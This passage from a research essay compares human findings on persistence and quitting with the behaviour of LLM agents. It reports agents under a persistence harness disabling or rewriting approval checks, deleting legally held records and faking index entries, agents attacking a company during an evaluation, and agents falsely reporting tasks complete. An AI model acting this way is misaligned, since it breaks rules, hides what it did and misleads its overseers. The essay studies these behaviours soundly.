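A restart of this kind doesn't count as persistence, but the model's response to it is informative. The model can repeat that the task is impossible, try another legitimate method, or take a shortcut it had previously avoided.

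Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, published in November, studied what happens when the only way to finish is to break a rule. They wrote three tasks:

- In the retention task, the agent had to shrink a store of records to below a size limit. Deleting everything it was allowed to delete wasn't enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold.
- In the release task, it had to put a new version of a program into service. This required an approval token that the release manager hadn't issued.
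- In the sharing task, it had to send a customer list to a partner. The list included customers whose data the privacy policy did not allow it to share.

The rules were in documents that came with the task, not in the user's instruction. The agent could always stop, report the problem and leave the protected records or data alone. Automatic checks of the final files, rather than a language model, determined whether it had broken a rule.

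The persistence harness added a line telling the agent not to stop until the task was "fully done". Whenever the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet, the harness prompted it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times. Lee and colleagues tested three open-weight models and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with 48 runs per model in each condition. Some conditions also had a simulated user, who sent a message each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop.

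| Share of runs that broke a rule | GLM-4.7-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | All three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persistence harness, no user | 47.9% | 33.3% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Persistence harness, no user | 79.2% | 72.9% | 54.2% | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Harness, silent user | 62.5% | 41.7% | 37.5% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Harness, user who says to continue | 64.6% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 48.6% | 6.2% |
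| Harness, user who expresses trust | 77.1% | 50.0% | 68.8% | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Harness, user who asks why | 52.1% | 33.3% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The harness raised the violation rate across all four models from 29.2 to 58.3 percent, and every model broke rules more often with it. Few of the violations were borderline. Some agents switched off the approval check in a file that said only the release manager could do so, and one rewrote the check. In the retention task, an agent deleted the protected files and then added fake entries to the index so the records would seem to be there.

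The harness gave the agents more chances to break the rule, so the increase does not have to mean that it made them more determined. Suppose the added line had no effect, and each of the six re-prompts gave an agent that had so far obeyed the rule a chance of just under 11 percent of breaking it. That alone would raise the open-weight models' rate from 38.9 to 68.8 percent. The re-prompts might also have changed how the agents understood the task. An agent that had tried to stop could reasonably have taken the reply to mean that stopping was unacceptable and that finishing mattered more than the rule. Sending a neutral message the same number of times, such as a request to confirm that the run is over, would help to separate these explanations.

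The violation rates are also in doubt because Lee and colleagues excluded 254 runs, most of them for returning nothing even after retries. If some of those empty responses were the model's way of stopping, excluding them made the rates look higher.

The harness improved performance on tasks that the agents could legitimately do. On ten difficult optimisation problems, the three open-weight models submitted a valid solution in 78.9 percent of runs with the harness and 60.0 percent without it, and made 2.5 times as many tool calls with it. The average quality score was 0.628 without the harness, 0.650 with the added instruction alone, and 0.780 after six re-prompts, so most of the gain came from re-prompting. Nearly all of the gain came by the fourth re-prompt.

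### What the user says

Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high unless the user questions the agent. When the user asked things like "are you confident in what you just did?" and approved the next step after getting an answer, the open-weight models' violation rate fell to 41.7 percent, close to the 38.9 percent without the persistence harness.

Judging by the paper's own figures, a silent user did nearly as well. With that user, simulated by a message saying that there had been no response, the rule-breaking rate was 47.2 percent, a difference of 8 runs out of 144, which could easily be chance. Every condition with a user also had an approval step before the agent's first change to a file or database. This step didn't block violations, but it may have made the agent more careful. The clearest contrast among the simulated users is between the one who asked why and the one who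 said "I trust you. Keep going", with whom the open-weight models broke rules in 65.3 percent of runs.

Lee and colleagues argue that inattentive supervision is common. They cite Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent.

Instructing the agent to keep a file of notes on what it was doing and the basis for each decision also reduced violations, without any user. Across Gemma, gpt-oss-20b and Luna, violations fell from 51.4 to 35.4 percent with the persistence harness still running. The same models reached 25.0 percent with the user who asked why. Luna's rate fell from 27.1 to 2.1 percent with the notes, but gpt-oss-20b's stayed at 54.2 percent even though it wrote them in every run.

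Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to persistence that comes from training. Their study was partly a response to an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in pursuit of their assigned tasks. Those agents were persistent because of their training, whereas Lee and colleagues used a harness to make agents persist. A developer can delete an instruction or switch off the re-prompts, but a habit from training stays in the weights and may appear when nobody has asked for persistence.

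### Differences that remain

The weights could still give each model a stable tendency, which would be the nearest thing to a trait. Lee and colleagues' results offer some support, since GLM-4.7-Flash broke rules most often and Luna least often in all six conditions. If only prompts and harnesses mattered, the order would not be so consistent.

The two models in the middle, Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, changed places depending on the set-up. They broke rules about equally often without the harness, but Gemma broke them much more often with it, and gpt-oss-20b broke them much more often when the user expressed trust. A model's behavior in one set-up is therefore not always enough to predict how it will compare with another model in a different one.

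The ranking also depends on the task. With the persistence harness and no user, Luna broke the rule in 11 of 16 retention runs (68.8 percent), compared with an average of 56.2 percent for the open-weight models. In the release task, Luna never broke the rule, while the open-weight models broke it in 97.9 percent of runs. Luna's low overall rate averages very different behaviours, as a Grit Scale score of 3 can.

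Some of the differences between models in these comparisons could come from the agent software that Lee and colleagues used. It has its own instruction to keep working until the task is complete, and the amount of this text varies by model family, so the models did not start from identical prompts. The study also measured rule-breaking, so it could miss the persistence of a model that refused to break a rule and spent all six re-prompts looking for permitted ways to save space.

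*Knowing When to Stop* avoids the second problem by counting steps, and the models it tested still differed widely in how often they used up their budget. Developers also assume in their advice that models differ in this respect. Anthropic lists "finishing long tasks" among the ways Claude Fable 5.2 differs from its predecessors, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the changes in Claude Haiku 5.5.

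A better test of whether persistence is a trait would run several models on the same solvable and unsolvable tasks under a range of prompts and harnesses, with the same text for each model. A persistence score would help predict behaviour if the model that persists longest under one prompt also tends to do so under the others. If the ranking keeps changing, a single score would mislead users, who would need separate measurements for each set-up.

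### Do people depend on instructions too?

Comparing a person's average persistence over many years with an agent's behaviour in one run would be unfair, because people's persistence on a particular task can also change with the instructions. Morton and Paul describe an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker on spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually score higher than women. When the researchers required everyone to answer every question, the difference effectively disappeared. Morton and Paul take this as evidence that confidence affects scores by changing how easily people give up.

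That requirement resembles the re-prompting harness more than "keep going", because it removed the option of skipping a question, just as the harness removed the option of ending the run. Performance improved in both cases, which suggests that some people and agents had been stopping when they could have succeeded.

The experiment doesn't show that a rule about answering questions made anyone grittier, and Credé and colleagues expect programmes designed to raise grit to have only weak effects on performance. An instruction can change what someone does on a test without changing their usual tendencies. The same is true of an agent, since neither a prompt nor a harness changes its weights.

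It isn't clear that people's persistence depends less on instructions than agents' does. Nobody has given Lee and colleagues' three tasks to human administrators, with and without an instruction not to leave the work unfinished and a supervisor who sends them back six times. Some would probably delete the records too. Unlike agents, people can remember the pressure the next day, ask colleagues whether the order was reasonable, or refuse to work for that supervisor again.

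## Which human findings still predict agent behaviour

Agents might persist and quit like people even if they have no fatigue, pride or regret. Barkett and colleagues make this argument about escalation of commitment. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, so models may reproduce the human habits in it without anyone intending it.

Psychological findings about quitting could predict an agent's behaviour even though the cause is different. In early training, a model learns to predict many passages about people who get stuck and then give up, try again or cheat. To predict them well, it has to learn which circumstances lead to which outcome. Later, when an agent's transcript fills with failures, the most likely continuation may be whatever people in that position usually did. Anthropic similarly traces Claude's functional emotions to early training on human writing.

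Models probably inherit human habits of persistence unevenly. People write more about heroic perseverance and dramatic collapse than about ordinary decisions to stop. Textbooks teach readers to ignore sunk costs, so a model learns that advice along with the sunk-cost bias. Reinforcement learning then changes many of the habits a model picked up from text.

Models can also act out experiments they have read about, as gpt-oss-120B did with conformity. Bose found the same with the framing effect, in which people take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss, even when the options are equivalent. The wording changes the share of people who choose the sure option by about 50 percentage points. For the model, the change was 2 points when the prompt described a routine task, 62 when it named the effect, and 79 when it named the effect and used invented scenarios.

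### Tired language in a waiting game

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave language models a version of the marshmallow test. In the original, a child could eat one sweet now or earn two by waiting. In this version, an agent had 20 steps. At each step it could claim a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. If it waited to the end, it received 2. Waiting carried no penalty, so stopping early only reduced the agent's reward.

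Eight models, all now old, went through 84,540 episodes and claimed the small reward early in 14,025 of them, about one in six. Another language model sorted the reasons the agents wrote just before claiming. Temptation made up 42.6 percent of the reasons in the first few steps but only 16.0 percent in the last six, when fatigue, a category that included boredom and accumulated effort, reached 19.7 percent.

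The agents' shift from temptation to weariness looks human, but nothing had tired them. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a closely related paper, explains that models have no sense of time, so the software told them at each step how many minutes had passed. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely learned how people talk about self-control and repeated it. They add that the task may have suggested the reasons the agents gave, since an agent cannot plausibly complain of a long wait at the first step.

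Another of their comparisons suggests that the stated reasons had little to do with the decision. Agents that could see what other agents were doing claimed the reward early about as often as isolated agents (odds ratio 0.99), but the two groups gave different explanations. Isolated agents cited fatigue in 13.4 percent of cases and never cited their peers. Agents that could see others cited fatigue in 7.7 percent of cases and their peers in 5.0 percent.

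The agent's behaviour did change when the prompt gave it a character to play. The odds of claiming the reward at any given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. As with the vice-president role in Barkett and colleagues' study, a model can act out a human pattern when the prompt gives it a human role.

### Goal commitment in people and models

Comparing choices is a better test of the inheritance argument than comparing explanations. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of people and language models in a game that Eleanor Holton and colleagues designed to study why people stay with a goal for too long.

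The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. Each turn, the game offers a certain number of each animal. Taking the same animal as before adds to the net, while taking a different one empties the net and starts again with the new animal. A full net earns a point. The numbers offered drift and occasionally jump, so the best animal to take changes.

Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 40 crabs. If crab offers have dropped to 5 a turn, filling the net will take 12 more turns. If octopus offers have jumped to 20 a turn, starting again with octopuses will take 5. The player should switch, even though it means losing the 40 crabs.

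Persistence bias is how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A player who always switches at the right moment scores 0. A positive score means switching too late, and a negative score too early. The calculation already allows for the real value of a half-full net, so a positive score reflects persistence beyond what the contents justify. Each model played 40 times.

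| Player | Persistence bias (mean) | Standard deviation | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 1.63 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 0.86 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 0.53 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 0.88 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 0.65 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | – | Fewer than people | – |

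The biases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did not differ significantly from the human bias, but GPT-5's was more than 40 percent larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and once in each of those 10. The human result therefore predicted the behaviour of two of the five models.

Even those two matches are doubtful. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people and more often picked the wrong animal when it switched, and Molinaro and colleagues think its human-like score came from playing badly in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures, but its games varied much less than people's. The human data were also public, so the researchers can't rule out that Gemini had trained on them.

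Centaur is the most awkward case for the inheritance argument. Its developers trained it on the results of psychology experiments to predict human choices, yet it was the only model to switch too early. Part of the reason may be noise, since Centaur often gave answers that weren't among the options and the researchers had to ask again. A player choosing at random among three animals would switch two times out of three, which would look like a lack of commitment.

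The study's main experiment shows a kind of persistence that people rarely display. On each of 144 turns in a potion-brewing game, 175 people and the five models freely chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54 percent of the time and got 40 percent of the recipes right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choice 93 percent of the time and got 7 percent right. In its median run it never found a recipe, although no potion had more than 24 possible ones, so it must have kept trying recipes that had already failed. In a version of the same game about acrobatic moves, it got 45 percent right. A person's persistence would probably depend much less on the game's theme.

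These results favour asking whether the condition each human finding depends on also exists for agents, rather than asking more broadly whether agents are like people.

### Persistence learned from waiting times

People learn from experience how long things usually take, and they adjust their persistence to match. Training can easily give agents the same kind of experience.

McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, gave 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall ten minutes to earn money. On each trial, participants could wait for 15 cents, which arrived after an unpredictable delay, or take 1 cent immediately and start a new trial two seconds later. For half of them, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. For the other half, most delays were short but some were very long.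 A quarter were under 0.8 seconds, half under 3.6 and three quarters under 15.9, while the longest were 90.

In the condition with delays of up to 12 seconds, someone who has waited 8 seconds knows that the money will arrive within 4 more, so the best policy is never to quit. This earns 15 cents every 8 seconds on average, or $11.25 in ten minutes. In the other condition, someone who has waited 3.6 seconds has an even chance of waiting at least another 12, and their expected remaining wait grows as they wait. The best policy in that condition is to quit after 1.4 to 3.4 seconds, which earns about the same.

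Participants were told nothing about the delays but learned quickly, and the groups began to differ after about a minute. On a scale that ran up to 11 seconds, the median participant was willing to wait 9.73 seconds when waiting was profitable and 3.34 seconds when it was not. The first group earned a median of $10.69 and the second $7.29. Further experiments in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) led to the same conclusion, that giving up on a reward one had chosen to wait for can be rational rather than a failure of self-control.

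This should carry over to agents because it depends on learning from outcomes, which reinforcement learning provides, and not on feeling. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on different tasks. Each try reduces the reward by 0.03, success adds 1 and an honest stop adds 0.1. In the first copy's tasks, the solution is equally likely to come on any of the first 12 tries. After 8 failures, it needs 2.5 more tries on average, so continuing is worth 1 − 0.075 = 0.925, compared with 0.1 for stopping, and training favours carrying on. In the second copy's tasks, three quarters of the solutions come within 16 tries and the rest are spread evenly over tries 17 to 90. After 16 failures, it needs 37.5 more tries on average, so continuing to the end is worth 1 − 1.125 = −0.125. Trying once more isn't worthwhile either, since the chance of success is only about 1 in 74. Training should therefore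 teach the second copy to quit after 16 failures, even though every task is solvable.

The lesson applies only when there is something to gain by stopping. The people in the mall had a limited session, so every second they spent waiting left less time for other trials. If the score counted only success and extra steps carried no penalty, both copies of the agent would learn to carry on.

McGuire and Kable's participants learned within minutes how long to wait, but an agent's weights are fixed by the time anyone uses it. If a user's tasks take much longer than the training tasks did, the agent's expectations about timing will be wrong until something in its transcript corrects them.

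Some evidence comes from agents that are not language models. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained agents to gather apples from patches that run out. Ecologists' rule for this situation is to leave a patch when its yield drops below the average for the whole area. The agents came close to following this rule but stayed somewhat too long. McGuire and three co-authors have proposed a reinforcement-learning model of how people adjust their waiting (listed among Boston University researchers' publications).

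Nobody seems to have tested this on language-model agents by varying how long success takes. Bogdanov and colleagues' waiting game comes closest, but the wait was always 20 steps, and every agent had that information in advance.

Some influences on human waiting will not transfer to agents. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) studied 50 people who had not eaten beforehand. Participants quit sooner when money was available at a faster rate, which an agent could learn to do. They also quit sooner after a drink containing calories, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

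### Close to finishing

Most students in Arkes and Blumer's study wanted to finish the plane, but we can't tell from the scenario whether they were persuaded by the $10 million already spent or by the plane being 90 percent complete.

According to *Too Close to Quit* (1998), a 1993 study by Donald Conlon and Howard Garland found that further investment in a research project seemed to depend on how complete it was rather than how much it had cost. The 1998 paper repeated the test with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced business students. It again found strong effects of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

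Being close to the end is often a good reason to continue. Suppose a project is worth 100 and has ten stages that cost 12 each. It isn't worth starting, because it would cost 120. After three stages, the remaining seven cost 84, so finishing is worthwhile. The tendency to finish a nearly complete project becomes a bias only when the last stage costs more than the finished project is worth, as it may have with the plane.

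Training that rewards only success could give an agent a similar tendency to press on when a task is nearly finished, even if the agent has no wish to finish. Runs that reach nine passing tests out of ten probably succeed more often than runs that reach two, so training would reinforce continuing from that point. The habit would then carry over to a task whose tenth test is impossible to pass.

An agent would, however, need some indication of how close it is to finishing, and its own progress reports can mislead. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away agents' means of continuing a task and told them that someone else was now responsible for it. The agents issued more status reports, and some of the added reports declared the task complete although no further work had been done. The paper notes that an agent may have meant only that it had nothing left to do. A false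 report still stays in the transcript, where it could influence later steps.

No study seems to have directly tested whether agents persist longer when a task is nearly complete. One could give an agent the same unfixable bug in two versions of a program, one passing nine of ten tests and the other passing two of ten, and keep the transcript length the same. If being close to completion increases persistence, the agent should work on the bug longer in the first version.

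### Remedies for escalation

If agents escalate their commitment for the same reasons people do, methods that help people stop should also help agents. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several such methods. Two of the most effective were making failure less threatening and setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them.

Limits set in advance should work at least as well for agents as for people, because the harness can enforce them automatically, for example by ending a run at 60 steps. A manager who has promised to cancel a project that misses its target can still find an excuse to continue it.

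Choosing the limit is difficult. At the earlier figure of a 20 percent chance of success per try on a solvable task, a limit of 5 tries would cut off 33 percent of solvable tasks before they succeeded. A limit of 10 would cut off 11 percent, and a limit of 20 about 1 percent. But the agent would use every try the limit allowed on each impossible task.

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) is the closest agent test. It studied whether an outside adviser could make a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, cheaper. At moments such as after repeated failures or at every tenth step, software consulted a separate controller, which could let the agent continue, suggest a different approach or abandon the run. The controller was a set of fixed rules, a small language model, a specialised decision model called Jev, or a placebo that chose at random and could not abandon the run. A fifth group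 of runs had no controller.

No controller abandoned any of the 315 runs. All 15 attempts at one hard task ended at the time limit or the $1 spending cap. Jev raised the average cost by 19 percent and left the success rate at 73.0 percent, the same as with no controller.

The fixed rules included a limit set in advance, which was to abandon a run after four failed commands in a row once the agent had used 40 percent of its steps. No run met this condition, probably because a stuck agent mixes failing commands with ones that work, such as opening a file. The caps on time and money stopped the hopeless runs because they did not depend on recognising that a run was hopeless.

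Vats's controllers are also relevant to another remedy, which is to let someone who did not make the original choice decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. They found no support for limiting escalation by reducing the risk of project failure, which is in some tension with Simonson and Staw's result on making failure less threatening.

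In people, a new decision-maker helps because they have no past choice to defend. The controllers had none either, yet they let every run continue, apparently because they lacked useful information. Vats replayed 72 decision points from runs without a controller. Of these, 64 percent came from runs that later failed, but Jev's estimates separated them from the successful runs barely better than chance. In their dead-end experiments, Xiao and Yu found no detectable difference between agents continuing their own work and agents continuing a predecessor's. A new decision-maker is therefore likely to help only if it has information the original agent lacked.

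Giving agents an accepted way to stop is a counterpart to making failure less threatening for people. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a tool for handing problems to a human sharply reduced the number of runs that reached the step limit.

Simonson and Staw also tested whether it helps to hold people accountable for how they decide rather than for the outcome. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce the accountability effect in 2021, despite copying the original procedure as closely as they could. In the closest experiment on AI, agents broke fewer rules with a user who asked for reasons than with one who expressed trust, but the experiment did not measure when agents quit.

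### The findings one by one

In the last column, "well" means the human finding is a good guide to what agents do, "poorly" means it is likely to mislead, and "untested" means no experiment on agents settles the question.

| Human finding | Driver in people | Counterpart in agents | Agent evidence | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus lapses during long work | Fatigue | A filling context window | Recall and accuracy fall as the text grows | Well for the lapse, poorly for rest as a cure |
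| Using willpower briefly weakens the next effort (ego depletion) | A supposed reserve of self-control | None | None, and the effect is close to zero even in people | Poorly |
| A day of hard mental work shifts choices towards easy options | Rising cost of effort | None | Waste does not rise consistently with the length of a run | Poorly |
| People ease off when extra effort brings little | Effort feels costly | A price on steps, if training or the prompt sets one | Kimi K3 spent more tokens for no measurable gain | Under stated conditions: steps have a price |
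| Better alternatives draw people away | Opportunity cost | Rare, since most agents have one assignment | One agent left the hardest of six problems for an easier one | Under stated conditions: several tasks share a budget |
| People keep poor options too long | Unclear | Habits from training | Agents made about 39 more tool calls after learning that they needed help | Under stated conditions: the model has done so on similar tasks |
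| People switch goals too late | Commitment to a goal | Differs by model | Two models matched people, two persisted more and one less | Poorly |
| Slow progress feels bad and prompts a rethink | Emotion as a signal | "Desperate" pattern in Claude | The pattern rises with failure, and strengthening it increases cheating | Under stated conditions: a shortcut is available |
| Boredom breaks unproductive loops | The goal loses its pull | None known | Agents repeat failed searches and commands | Poorly |
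| Letting go of hopeless goals goes with less distress | Relief from failure | Unknown | None | Untested |
| Past spending keeps people going | Dislike of waste | Weak at most | gpt-oss-120B showed no effect in investment stories | Poorly |
| People defend their own failed choices | Self-justification | None found | Agents left their own and others' dead ends equally often | Poorly |
| Sticking with a failing choice earns trust | Reputation | None across sessions | None that isolates reputation | Untested |
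| Grit is stable over years | Personality | Weights | Some models kept their rank for rule-breaking across six set-ups | Under stated conditions: same prompt, harness and kind of task |
| People score higher when they can't skip questions | They stop giving up early | A harness that re-prompts | More valid solutions, but also more broken rules | Under stated conditions: a permitted solution exists |
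| People match persistence to the delays they have met | Learning from outcomes | Reinforcement learning | Foraging agents come close to the best rule, with no test on language models | Untested, but likely if training rewards stopping |
| Being nearly finished keeps people going | Wish to complete | Possibly a habit from training | None | Untested |
| Limits set in advance curb escalation | Commitment before the setback | Caps in the harness | Caps ended hopeless runs that controllers let continue | Well, if the harness enforces them |
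| Making failure less threatening helps people stop | Less to defend | An accepted way to hand over | A hand-over tool cut runs reaching the step limit from 34 to 6.7 percent | Under stated conditions: instructions say when to use it |
| A new decision-maker is readier to stop | No earlier choice to defend | None, since there is no attachment to remove | Outside controllers abandoned no runs | Poorly, unless the newcomer has new information |
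| Having to justify decisions reduces escalation | Accountability | A user who asks why | Fewer broken rules, with no measure of quitting | Untested |

### An agent stuck for four hours

Suppose a coding agent has spent four hours trying to get a company's old billing program to run on a new server. It has patched the same outdated component in 30 slightly different ways, and each attempt has failed with a similar error. The harness has compacted the transcript twice. The agent's instructions are to persist until the task is complete, and it has money left in its budget.

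The research on humans supports conflicting predictions. An engineer in this position would be tired and fed up, and might drift towards easier tasks or try something else out of boredom. But the engineer might also keep going with the same approach because they had already spent four hours on it or because it was their own idea.

The agent's behaviour is easier to predict from its training, prompt and transcript. Because it was rewarded only for success, it has probably learned that trying again can bring a reward and stopping doesn't, and the prompt reinforces this. The 30 similar patches in its transcript make another one likely. Compaction may make repetition worse, as it did in Qwen3-8B's runs when summaries replaced older history. So the agent will probably keep patching the component until it reaches a limit, unless it finds a shortcut or declares success on an easier version of the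 task.

An engineer might also carry on, so watching the agent for another hour would not show which account is right. The accounts differ more clearly about what would happen if the user stepped in.

| What the user does | Forecast from human findings | Forecast from training, prompt and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the run overnight | The agent returns fresher and more willing to change course | No change |
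| Tells the agent that a colleague chose the approach | The agent drops it more readily | Little or no change |
| Gives the full transcript to a new copy of the model | The newcomer has nothing to defend and changes course | No change |
| Starts a new copy with no record | A fresh mind finds another way | The new copy may well begin with the same patch |
| Replaces the 30 attempts with a short note on what failed, and asks for a method that leaves the component alone | Some help, though an engineer would still remember the attempts | A clear change of approach |
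| Allows five more tries, then has the harness hand the problem to a person | Helps if the engineer keeps to the limit | The run ends on time |

A pause and a new copy make no difference because each call to the model already starts from the transcript alone.

A user is better off changing the record or the limits than encouraging the agent or letting it rest. But changing the record may not solve the problem. In Gumaan's experiments, replacing failed calls with descriptions reduced repetition but did not make small models more successful, and the billing program may be unable to run on the new server.

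The forecast also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever changed goals in the fishing game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about as readily as people did, so a user who has seen a particular model get stuck should give that more weight than any general rule. The forecast about the colleague is the least certain, because Xiao and Yu tested that label on notes covering ten steps, and an agent might respond to it differently when its transcript contains four hours of its own decisions.
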